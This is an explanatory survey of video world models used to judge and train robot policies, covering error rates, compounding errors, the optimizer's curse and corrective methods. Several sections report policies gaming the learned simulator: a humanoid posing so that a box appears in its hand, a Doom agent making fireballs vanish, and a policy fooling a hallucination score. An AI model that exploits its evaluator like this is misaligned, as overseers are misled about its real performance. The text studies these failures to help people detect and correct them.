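Real outcomes offer a more direct correction. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events, so they learn from what actually happened. In one of its methods, the agent receives a note after each simulated day listing its past commitments, how they turned out and statistics such as the number of false alarms. In another, three agents start at the same time, and the researchers drop the weaker ones based on their results so far.

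A shop could do something similar with returns and complaints. In the A/B example, the chatbot would first recommend B, and the shop would find that only 50% of B's buyers were satisfied, not the predicted 80%. Once the shop corrected that forecast, A's simulated 60% would look better, so the chatbot would start recommending A. The shop would then learn that 90% of A's buyers were satisfied.

But this correction happens only if the forecast for B was too optimistic. If the world model had correctly predicted 70% satisfaction for B and wrongly predicted 60% for A, the chatbot would keep recommending B, and the results would match the forecast. The shop would learn that A satisfies 90% of buyers only if some customers bought A against the chatbot's advice, or if the shop deliberately recommended it to a few.

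## Robot policies judged from generated video

Researchers can check a prediction about a short robot task in seconds. A world model generates a video of a robot attempting the task, a real robot attempts it from the same starting position, and people compare the results. Several groups made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, as people began to judge robot policies from generated video instead of real trials. Real trials are slow, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and some are too dangerous to run.

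### Testing Gemini Robotics inside Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for a two-armed tabletop robot. The policies were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next second of arm movements. The world model was Veo 2, a general video generator that the team trained further on robot recordings. It takes the current camera images and a sequence of future arm positions, and generates what the cameras would record. The robot has four cameras (one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist), and the model generates all four views together.

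A test starts from real images of a scene, but the real robot doesn't move. The policy chooses its movements, Veo generates the resulting images, and the policy chooses its next movements from those images. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The main test covered five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The team ran eight versions of the policy through these tests, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. The videos could therefore help someone choose the best version but would mislead them about how often it works.

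One of the study's two measures of agreement, the *mean maximum rank violation*, ignores such errors by design. For each policy, it is the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, averaged over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the videos show 50%, 25% and 30%. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so the score is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.07. If the videos had shown 50%, 30% and 25%, the score would be a perfect 0, even though every rate would still be far too low.

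#### Unusual and dangerous scenes

The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image editor altered the overhead picture, and another version of Veo filled in the other three views to match. Each edit introduced a colored cloth in the background, a small plush toy, a large plush toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The researchers then built real copies of the edited scenes and ran five of the policies in them.

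For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real trials confirmed this order, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though these figures rest on only a few data points, one for each kind of change. The simulator also compared the five policies well in scenes with toys or cloths. With unfamiliar objects, all five did so badly that their results barely differed, but the videos were still useful because they showed what went wrong. In one, the policy was supposed to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

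To look for dangerous behavior, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and kept only those where the danger depended on what the robot did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers staged these scenes with props. This is a good use of a forecast because nobody has to get hurt to discover the problem. But these are examples rather than a measured rate, and restaging scenes where the video showed danger cannot reveal dangers that the simulator missed.

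The simulator had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more as a future goal.

### Outcome preservation

Judging a real robot by generated video assumes that the video ends in the same success or failure as a real attempt would. *No Free Checker* calls this outcome preservation. A rollout can break it through a *false success*, where the video shows the robot completing a task that it would have failed in reality, or a *false failure*, where the robot fails only in the video. Veo's low success rates mean that false failures outnumbered false successes in the main test. False failures may lead people to reject a good policy, but false successes are usually worse because they make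 a bad policy look ready for use.

Even a very accurate world model would predict some outcomes incorrectly. A real robot may grasp a cup on one attempt and drop it on another from what looks like the same starting position, because of differences too small for its cameras to record.

### Where the video stops being believable

*PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared 154 short tasks in generated video with the same tasks on a real two-armed robot. The tasks were steps in sorting cubes by size, stacking bowls and stacking blocks. As in the Veo study, the policy acted on generated images. It planned 50 movements at a time, the world model generated 15 images covering the first 45 of them, and the policy used the last image to plan again. A rollout lasted at most five rounds.

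Three judges labeled each real and generated attempt as a success or a failure. They also marked the first frame that showed an obvious hallucination, such as a cube disappearing, two camera views showing the same object in different places, or a block resting on nothing. The *hallucination-free ratio* is the position of that frame divided by the length of the rollout, averaged over judges and rollouts. A rollout with no obvious hallucination counts as 100%.

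The baseline was Ctrl-World, the 2025 world model whose imagined successes had served as training data for a robot arm.

| | Sorting cubes | Stacking bowls | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the real robot | 83.3% | 96.7% | 50.0% |
| Success rate in Ctrl-World | 11.5% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Success rate in PiL-World | 68.3% | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| Hallucination-free ratio, Ctrl-World | 39.5% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
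| Hallucination-free ratio, PiL-World | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.0% |

The gap between success rates in the real world and in generated video averaged 63.2 percentage points with Ctrl-World and 12.0 with PiL-World. The average hallucination-free ratio rose from 41.5% to 70.1%, with the smallest improvement in block stacking. A block that lands slightly off center can bring down the tower, so a small error in the video can change the outcome.

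The hallucination-free ratio indicates how much of a forecast a rater can reasonably watch. But it counts only the errors that judges notice, so it misses those that look natural, such as a bowl sliding two centimeters too far.

The success-rate gap compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If 10 failures look like successes and 10 successes look like failures, the gap is zero even though 20 rollouts are misjudged.

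### Failures that look like successes

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) counted the two kinds of error separately. Four policies made 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks in a conventional physics simulator, which determined whether each attempt succeeded. The world models received the starting images and the complete list of movements and generated a video of each attempt. People who did not know which model had made a video then judged whether it showed a success. The study used no real robots, so the results show how well the videos match a physics simulator, which has its own errors.

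| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that looked like successes | 83 of 96 | 85 of 96 |
| Failures that looked like successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Attempts with the right outcome | 83.75% | 90.42% |
| Average error in success rate (percentage points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Correlation between success rates | 0.860 | 0.964 |

The last two rows compare success rates across 24 combinations of task, policy and visual difficulty, with ten attempts in each. Ctrl-World's videos tended to show failed grasps as successful. Of the 109 attempts that looked successful in its videos, 26 had actually failed, or almost one in four. For DreamTrue, the figure was 12 of 97, or about one in eight.

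Ctrl-World was too optimistic here and far too pessimistic in the PiL-World study. This is probably because the movements here were fixed in advance, while in the PiL-World study the policy had to react to generated images, where a blurred or missing cube could make it act wrongly. The tasks and training data also differed. Since a world model's errors can change direction between studies, people can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

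The optimism probably comes from the training data. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model that has rarely seen a grasp miss may learn that objects rise whenever the gripper does. Ma and colleagues therefore included failed attempts in PiL-World's training data. Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that grasps might miss, then trained DreamTrue on automatic scores of the resulting videos. This training reduced the share of videos with implausible interactions from 48% to 6% on a separate set of altered movements.

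#### Unfamiliar movements

If world models have learned mostly from skilled behavior, they should do worse on clumsy or unusual behavior. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldSimProbe* with six world models and three physics simulators. For part of the study, people rated 750 generated rollouts, split equally by whether the robot's movements came from an expert demonstration, a policy early in its training, or a different task. In the last group, the robot might make stacking motions in a scene set up for something else.

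Three people compared each rollout with the physics simulator's video of the same movements. In the 500 rollouts with early-policy or mismatched movements, they judged that the generated robot followed its commands only 42.2% of the time. When a language model that can process images judged the same rollouts, the figure was 91.7%. The model agreed with people on 88% of the expert rollouts but on only 45% of the early-policy and mismatched ones. Replacing human viewers with such a model would therefore hide the generated robot's failures to follow commands in the rollouts where they are most serious.

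The world models also generated video of objects responding to a touch that should not have occurred. Co and colleagues found this error in all 50 of the incorrect interactions they examined. In one test, the arm moved as if to pick something up, but the commands kept its gripper open, so the object should have stayed where it was. The six models passed this test only 38.6% of the time on average.

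Another experiment gradually increased an error in the robot's movements while it stacked cubes. In the physics simulator, the robot began to fail consistently once the error reached 0.05. In videos generated by two world models, consistent failure began only at 0.374 for LingBot-VA and 1.78 for Cosmos-3-Nano, about 7 and 36 times the simulator's threshold. This is a single case study, but over a wide range of errors, a viewer would have seen the robot succeed in the videos when it consistently failed in the simulator.

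These results matter for training from human comparisons because people have to judge the agent early on, when it behaves badly. Forecasts would be least reliable when the agent most needs correcting. They might improve as the agent does, since all six world models scored 10.8 to 16.1 points higher for a policy late in training than for an early one, on a 100-point scale of how closely the robot's motion matched.

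### Good averages, unreliable rollouts

PiL-World's success rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones across tasks and versions of the policy. *WorldGym* also reports a high correlation with real success rates, using an automatic judge. These correlations don't measure whether a person can trust an individual video from such a model.

Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a world model gets the outcome wrong in a random quarter of rollouts. The videos will show the first policy succeeding in 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35% of rollouts, and the others in 50% and 65%. With enough rollouts, the correlation between the real success rates and those in the videos approaches 1, even though a quarter of the videos show the wrong outcome. The correlation would also approach 1 if the model ignored the scene and drew successes at random at each policy's true rate,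 but the second policy's videos would then match the real outcomes only half the time.

Similarly, on a smaller scale, DreamTrue's 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost canceled, so its overall success rate was off by less than half a percentage point even though 23 of the 240 videos had the wrong outcome. A mix of easy and hard tasks can also raise the correlation. In the PiL-World study, stacking bowls almost always worked and stacking blocks worked half the time, so a model could get some of its correlation just by reflecting which task was easier.

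Accuracy on single rollouts can be low. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, tested their world model on two sets of clips, each half successes and half failures. An automatic judge identified the true outcome from the generated videos 75% of the time on one set and 66% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the judge rather than the world model.

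A rater who compares clips needs individual rollouts to be right. The counts from the DreamTrue study give a rough idea of what would happen if errors in the two clips were independent:

| What really happened | What the rater sees | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, one failure | The true outcomes | 71% | 81% |
| One success, one failure | The outcomes reversed | 2% | 1% |
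| Two failures | One success, one failure | 30% | 15% |

When one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the generated videos seldom show the rater the reverse. Most of the remaining pairs look like ties, which wastes the rater's time but does little harm. Pairs in which both attempts fail are worse because the rater will often reward a success that never happened. Most pairs may be double failures early in training.

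As with the chatbot's simulated outcomes, showing more rollouts would not correct a consistent error. If the world model always showed a certain clumsy grasp succeeding, a policy trained inside it could learn to use that grasp.

### When people expect the wrong outcome

Raters might catch some false outcomes by noticing that a video looks wrong, but this works only if what looks right to people is also what happens. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, studied this with 62 recordings of a falling ball, cube or spinning top. They cut each recording when someone released the object and again when it landed, and had six video models generate what came next. In a separate test covering 20 of these moments, 15 people saw only the last frame before the cut and a short description, then wrote down what they expected.

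In one case, a red cube had just hit the surface. In the real recording, it stayed where it landed, as 4 of the 15 people had predicted. Two of the video models, Cosmos-3 and Runway, wrongly showed it moving, but more people (6 of the 15) had predicted that kind of movement.

This was an exception. On average, 61% of people predicted what really happened after a release, while 52% predicted what the best-matching model generated. After an impact, the figures were 47% and 39%. The participants never rated the videos, so the study does not show directly that they would have preferred the false one. They plausibly could have, particularly after an impact, when their predictions varied more.

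Raters who judge forecasts by plausibility will tend to reject surprising ones. Yet a forecast is most valuable when it shows something the rater did not expect, such as boxes piling up in front of a fire exit. A world model trained on these ratings could learn to confirm what people already believe.

The study also found that a forecast can show the right event at the wrong time. Runway and Google's Veo 3.1, which received only a single frame, showed the object falling in 95.8% of the release clips, but the typical delay before the fall was 1.73 seconds for Runway and 0.94 seconds for Veo. The real fall took about 0.2 seconds. Runway's object began to fall within the first second in only 22.9% of clips, so a rater who watched a one-second Runway forecast would usually have seen the object hanging in the air.

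### How errors add up over a long forecast

All the robot forecasts described here last seconds. Longer ones give a world model more opportunities to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.99ⁿ:

- After 50 steps, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.
- After 500 steps, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

To have a 90% chance of getting through 500 steps without an error, the model could make an average of only about one error in 4,700 steps. For an hour at 15 steps per second, the limit would be about one in 500,000.

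The 99% figure is close to what PiL-World's results suggest for block stacking. Suppose its rollouts lasted the full five rounds, or 225 movements, and a first hallucination was equally likely at every movement. The hallucination-free ratio of 43% for block stacking would then correspond to about 99.1% reliability per movement, and the 83.3% for sorting cubes to about 99.8%. This small difference would mean that about 13% of the block rollouts and 69% of the cube rollouts reached the end without an obvious hallucination.

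But errors are probably not independent. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video world models, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that a model bases later predictions on the images it has already generated, including any errors in them. If a cube comes out slightly too far to the left, the model continues from the wrong position. The policy also sees the misplaced cube and may reach for it in a way the model has rarely encountered, which makes another error more likely. A model that is 99% reliable on single steps from real images may therefore be less reliable at step 200 of a generated rollout.

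Errors can also cluster in certain scenes, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose a world model is always right in half of all scenes and 98% reliable per step in the other half. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but about half of its 500-step rollouts will be free of errors, rather than the 0.7% the simple calculation gives. A rater would need to know which kind of scene a forecast comes from, because the average reliability doesn't describe either kind.

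Some errors in the generated video don't change the outcome. If a robot puts a cup three centimeters from where the video showed it, the cup is still on the shelf. An error of that size matters more when the robot is stacking blocks. The policy may also correct for a misplaced cube in the generated image by adjusting its grasp, as it would in reality.

A generated video can look right in every frame and still be wrong because the model failed to keep track of something. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an ice cube melts while hidden from view. Most current methods for extending a world model's memory store what was visible, so the ice cube may reappear unmelted. A forecast of the storeroom has the same problem with the boxes blocking the exit, because the robot stacked them outside the picture.

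## Agents that exploit errors in the world model they are trained in

In 2026, researchers trained a humanoid robot's policy to lift a box by having it practice only in video generated by a world model. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose without grasping anything, and the world model then showed the box jumping into the hand. In another generated video, the hand stayed well away from the box, but the box slid toward it. The policy exploited these errors, so its performance kept improving in the world model while it learned nothing that would lift a real box.

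### Seven rounds of corrections

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1 robot had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it above a table. The team recorded 16.5 hours of varied movements on the real robot and trained a world model on them to predict what the robot's camera would show after each command. People marked the frames that belonged to demonstrations of the task, and a reward model learned to recognize such frames. The team then trained the policy from scratch in generated episodes of about six seconds.

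The researchers don't explain why the box jumped. A likely reason is that a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the world model learned that the two go together.

They used the exploits to find out where the world model was wrong. When a policy earned artificially high rewards, they ran it on the real robot, where the box did not jump into the hand, and recorded what happened. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings each time and 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they took the world model trained on the original 16.5 hours, trained it for 3,000 more updates on everything collected so far, and gave it a new reward model.

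In the published before-and-after comparison, the corrected world model no longer shows the box jumping or sliding. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations lifted it in 7 of 10. That difference is too small to show which policy is better. Amigo and colleagues do not report a success rate for each round, so it is unclear how much each round helped or whether a few would have been enough.

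The researchers also looked for errors by wearing a headset and controlling the simulated robot themselves. As with the human driving in Car Racing, this finds only the errors that a person thinks to look for. A policy in training can find others, but then someone has to run the exploiting policy on a real robot. That does little harm when the robot just holds an empty hand in the air, but in a dangerous task it would cause the accidents that training in a world model is supposed to prevent.

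A rater who watched all of either video would have noticed the box teleport, but the last second of the first video showed only a hand holding a box. If raters reject every trick they can see, the tricks that still earn reward are the ones they can't see, such as a grip that holds in the video but would slip in reality.

Showing raters several forecasts of the same plan would only partly help them spot the world model's errors. Amigo and colleagues generated eight predictions for each of 64 recorded trajectories and measured the ratio of how much the predictions differed from one another to how far they were from the truth. The ratio would be about 1 if the differences were a good guide to the error. It was 0.67 for the main world model and 0.28 for a smaller model that the team used to speed up training and described as "confidently wrong".

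### Monsters that never fire

The problem has existed since the first modern world models. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters in the scene throw fireballs, and the score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from ever firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

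They made the world model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on any particular error. A setting called the temperature controls how random the predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with the highest predicted score did no better than chance. Enough randomness made the world model harder than the real game, so the agent scored higher in reality than in the model. Someone choosing by the world model's scores alone would have picked a setting of 0.10, which was the worst. Finding the best setting, 1.15, required testing in the real game.

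### Why the best-looking forecast is usually too good

The agents in these examples trained against the world model for a long time. Making many forecasts and picking the best is much simpler, and it also favors errors.

Suppose a world model forecasts the value of each of 1,000 plans. The true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Each forecast equals the plan's true value plus a normally distributed random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

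| Standard deviation of the errors | Forecast for the best-looking plan | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.6 | about 2.3 |
| 3 | about 10.3 | about 1.0 |

No single forecast is biased, but the plan with the highest forecast has usually had a large error in its favor. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

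Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between plans, and κ is how far above the mean the best of K random draws falls on average, in standard deviations. For 1,000 plans, κ is about 3.24. If the real differences and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, their variances add up to 2, so σ is 1.41 and h² is one half. The best forecast is then 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6, and half of that is overstatement.

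The effect doesn't require any of the plans to be designed to fool anyone. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The optimizer's curse* and described the disappointment that follows. In their example, which the reference article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

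A rater who approves only plans that look good causes a similar inflation without any search. Suppose every plan is worth −1, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the rater approves any plan with a forecast above 0. The rater will approve about 16% of these harmful plans. The forecasts for the approved plans are too high by 1.53 on average, so these plans appear to be worth about 0.5.

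Picking the plan with the best forecast can still be worthwhile. In the first row of the table, the chosen plan is worth 2.3, while a random plan would be worth 0 on average. The method works badly when some forecasts are much less reliable than others. Suppose 500 of the plans are familiar, with a forecast error of 1, and 500 are unlike anything in the world model's training data, with an error of 3. The familiar plan with the highest forecast is forecast at about 4.3 and is worth about 2.1. The unfamiliar plan with the highest forecast is forecast at about 9.6 and is worth about 1.0. The search will almost always pick the unfamiliar plan, even though it is worth less.

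Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull every forecast toward the average and pull less reliable forecasts further. In this example, they multiply familiar forecasts by 0.5 and unfamiliar ones by 0.1. The familiar plan then scores 2.1 and the unfamiliar one 1.0, so the search picks the familiar plan. If all forecasts were equally unreliable, the correction would give the rater more realistic expectations but leave the choice unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of this bias in randomized experiments, likewise separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is, and shows that the best correction depends on the purpose.

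The correction requires knowing how reliable each forecast is, which is hard for plans unlike any in the recordings. The example also understates the problem in training, because its forecast errors are scattered at random over a fixed list of plans. A policy in training changes step by step and can move toward any region where the forecasts are too high.

### When a world model reverses a ranking

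*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a world model could be good enough to rule out this kind of failure. Its definition concerns the order in which a world model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in reality and J′(π) its average total reward according to the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

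J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

The world model ranks the two in the wrong order. The chatbot that steered customers from option A to option B exploited such an error.

The main theorem states that almost every imperfect world model is exploitable if the set of possible policies contains some policy together with all slightly different versions of it. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in the order of their real performance, and cases where all policies are equally good in reality or according to the model. The theorem still applies if the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that are close to deterministic.

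A constructed example shows why such disagreements are common. A robot moves heavy and light boxes and can grip each one carefully or quickly. Let x be the share of heavy boxes it grips carefully and y the share of light ones. Always gripping carefully would save 3 heavy boxes and 2 light ones a day, so the true value is 3x + 2y. The world model underestimates the benefit for light boxes and predicts 3x + y.

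| Policy | x | y | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful with both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| More careful with light boxes | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Always careful | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The world model reverses the order of the first two policies, so it is exploitable. The proof generalizes this example by comparing, at any policy, the direction of change that raises the true value fastest with the direction that raises the predicted value fastest. If the directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the two rankings disagree about that change. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the value function guarantees that the two rankings agree everywhere.

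The example also shows that "exploitable" may mean little in practice. Always being careful is the best policy both in reality and according to the world model, so an agent that fully maximizes the predicted value still ends up with the right policy.

#### Short lists of policies

Choosing from a short list of policies might avoid reversals. Skalse and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for reward functions in 2022. Under mild conditions, every reward function has a meaningful alternative that ranks a finite list of policies differently only by creating or breaking ties, without reversing any pair.

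No similar guarantee covers world models. The paper's counterexample has two situations, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes the same action in both situations, so it is rewarded in only one. The three policies keep the same order however the world moves between the situations, so every world model ranks them correctly and none changes which policies tie. This disproves the general guarantee, but it is not a case of exploitation, because no world model could mislead anyone about which of these policies is better.

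When a rater compares two forecasts, the theory gives no general reason to expect the resulting ranking of the plans to be right or wrong, so the rater needs evidence about those particular plans.

#### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a weaker property. A world model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses two policies and the difference between them is larger than ε both in reality and according to the model. The paper then derives a *safe horizon*, the longest horizon at which the size of the model's errors alone guarantees that no such reversal exists:

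H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The error δ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next. It is 0 for a perfect model and at most 1. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and a reversal matters only if it loses more than one step's full reward, so ε is 1. Then H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps. If the world model is a hundred times more accurate, with δ at 0.0001, the safe horizon extends only to 101 steps. As a rule of thumb, a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is always safe.

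For the storeroom robot's hour of 54,000 steps, ruling out every reversal larger than a tenth of the maximum total reward would require a δ of about one in 490,000. That is close to the earlier estimate of how rare errors must be in an hour-long forecast, but that estimate was an average over steps, while δ must be this small in every situation the robot could get into. If in even one situation the world model assigns probability 1 to a box jumping into the hand, which never happens in reality, then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1.

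#### What the worst case leaves open

The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so a longer plan is not necessarily unsafe. The paper compares its limits with the actual reversals in small examples with three situations and a horizon of 10 steps. In one, δ was 0.14 and the theory could rule out only reversals larger than 5.58, but there were no reversals of any size. In another, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, while a world model with a smaller δ of 0.64 had a reversal of 4.35. How much harm an error does depends heavily on where it occurs, which δ doesn't measure. These examples don't show what is typical, because the researchers found the two exploitable models by searching through random ones.

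The theorems also don't give the probability that training will find a large reversal, and on an easy task it may not. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a planning method, compared predicted and actual rewards on a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers attribute this to the short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which keeps the agent from following a mistaken forecast for long. In the Doom and humanoid experiments, by contrast, the policies acted in the world model for many steps, and training did find large errors.

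The theory applies when there are a finite number of situations and the agent can observe each one completely, which isn't true of a robot that sees the world through a camera. Nobody can measure δ for a real robot either, because that would require knowing what actually happens after every possible action in every situation. The safe horizon therefore gives raters a reason to prefer short forecasts, but they can't use it to calculate how many seconds of a forecast to trust.

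### Starting forecasts near the difficult moment

Several groups have tried to train robots in world models they know to be imperfect. Their policies are usually vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies first learn by imitating demonstrations and then practice in generated video.

When a forecast starts at the beginning of a task, errors accumulate before it reaches the difficult part. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts some of the forecasts used for practice from real images recorded shortly before the original policy typically fails, such as just before a grasp. It also updates the world model once during training with recordings of the improved policy.

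The team tested this on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, with policies trained on one demonstration of each task. The average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in the LIBERO simulator with the same number of rollouts, 2,500 for each group of ten tasks, reached only 44.6%. In tests on two real robot arms, with 30 trials for each of three tasks, the success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other.

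The researchers also tested the two changes separately on two groups of tasks. Starting every forecast at the beginning of the task lowered the average success rate from 82.5% to 79.7%. The source of the world model's training data made a larger difference:

| Rollouts used to train the world model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
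| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more rollouts of the old policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy reaches.

The training curves show that, before the update, success in the generated videos could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. A rater watching those videos would have seen some improvement that did not carry over to the test environment. After the update, success in the videos matched success in the test environment more closely.

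A forecast that starts near the difficult moment, with a real image of the hand at the cup, is shorter and therefore more likely to show the rater correctly whether the grasp will work. But choosing starting points this way covers only trouble that people already know about. WoVR uses one starting point per task, based on where the original policy usually fails, so the rater could miss a new exploit somewhere else. These short forecasts also can't show distant consequences. The storeroom robot would already have to be about to block the exit before anyone could start a forecast there.

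### Marking forecasts that look unreliable

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the world model fixed and trained a second network to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video is. To create training examples, they had the world model generate video from recorded actions and compared it with the real recordings. They combined the differences in image content, depth and motion with an image-quality score to get a "hallucination score". The second network learned to predict this score from the generated video and the robot's actions alone, so it also works when no real recording exists.

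During training, the score reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × reward

The score lies between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, as in most of the experiments, a success with a score of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.85 instead of 1, and a success with the worst possible score still receives 0.7. The penalty therefore makes the policy favor believable successes over unbelievable ones, but the policy still receives far more reward for an imaginary success than for an honest failure.

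On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged a 63.7% success rate, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the update to the world model. With α set to 0.3, the score raised the success rate by 8.0 points in one group and 2.6 in another but lowered it by 2.4 in the third, where a full-strength penalty worked better. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

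In a small side experiment, people labeled 50 pieces of generated video and judged that 18 contained hallucinations. Given a hallucinated piece and a faithful one, the score ranked the hallucinated piece as less reliable 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked the hallucinated piece lower only 31% of the time, so hallucinated pieces usually had better image quality. A rater who trusts sharp video more than blurry video could easily trust the wrong forecasts.

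The hallucination score is the easiest of the remedies to give a rater, because an interface could show it next to each forecast. It could warn raters that a forecast may be wrong, but they couldn't judge the outcome from it. The score measures how far the predicted video departs from what a camera would record, and even a small departure can change the outcome. A forecast that accurately predicts footage from a tampered camera would also get a good score.

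The 50 pieces also came from recorded trajectories, not from a policy trained against the score. Such a policy gets more reward for errors that the network misses, so the score may be least reliable when the rater most needs it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about restricting training to situations where the world model is reliable. This restriction is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that the policy has improved in reality.

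### Returning real rollouts to the world model

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) correct the world model using real attempts by the policy trained in it. They start with recordings of successes and near misses, in which the robot fails because its hand is slightly out of place. The world model learns to predict both the video and whether the attempt succeeds. They train a policy in the world model, run it in the real environment, and add its attempts to the recordings. They then train the world model further on the larger collection and train a fresh copy of the original policy in the corrected version.

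| Real task | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure in the first two columns comes from 30 real attempts. If the last column does too, the second round added four successes per task, which chance alone could explain. The total improvement across both rounds is more convincing.

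In the first round, the policy also learned to exploit an error in the world model. It moved in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model predicted the effect of this movement inaccurately. The next world model learned from recordings of such behavior, and the policy trained in it moved more precisely.

The near misses may be more valuable to a rater than the loop. People checked whether generated videos ended in the same success or failure as the real recordings. On three tasks, the outcomes matched in 90–92% of cases. When the researchers left the near misses out of the training data, agreement fell to 54–66%. This supports the earlier suspicion that training mostly on successes makes failed grasps look successful.

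The loop gives raters evidence of how earlier forecasts for similar behavior turned out, which a better-looking video can't provide. It works for errors that show up in the recordings, but the next policy may find new ones. The predicted video also degrades badly after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left longer tasks to future work.

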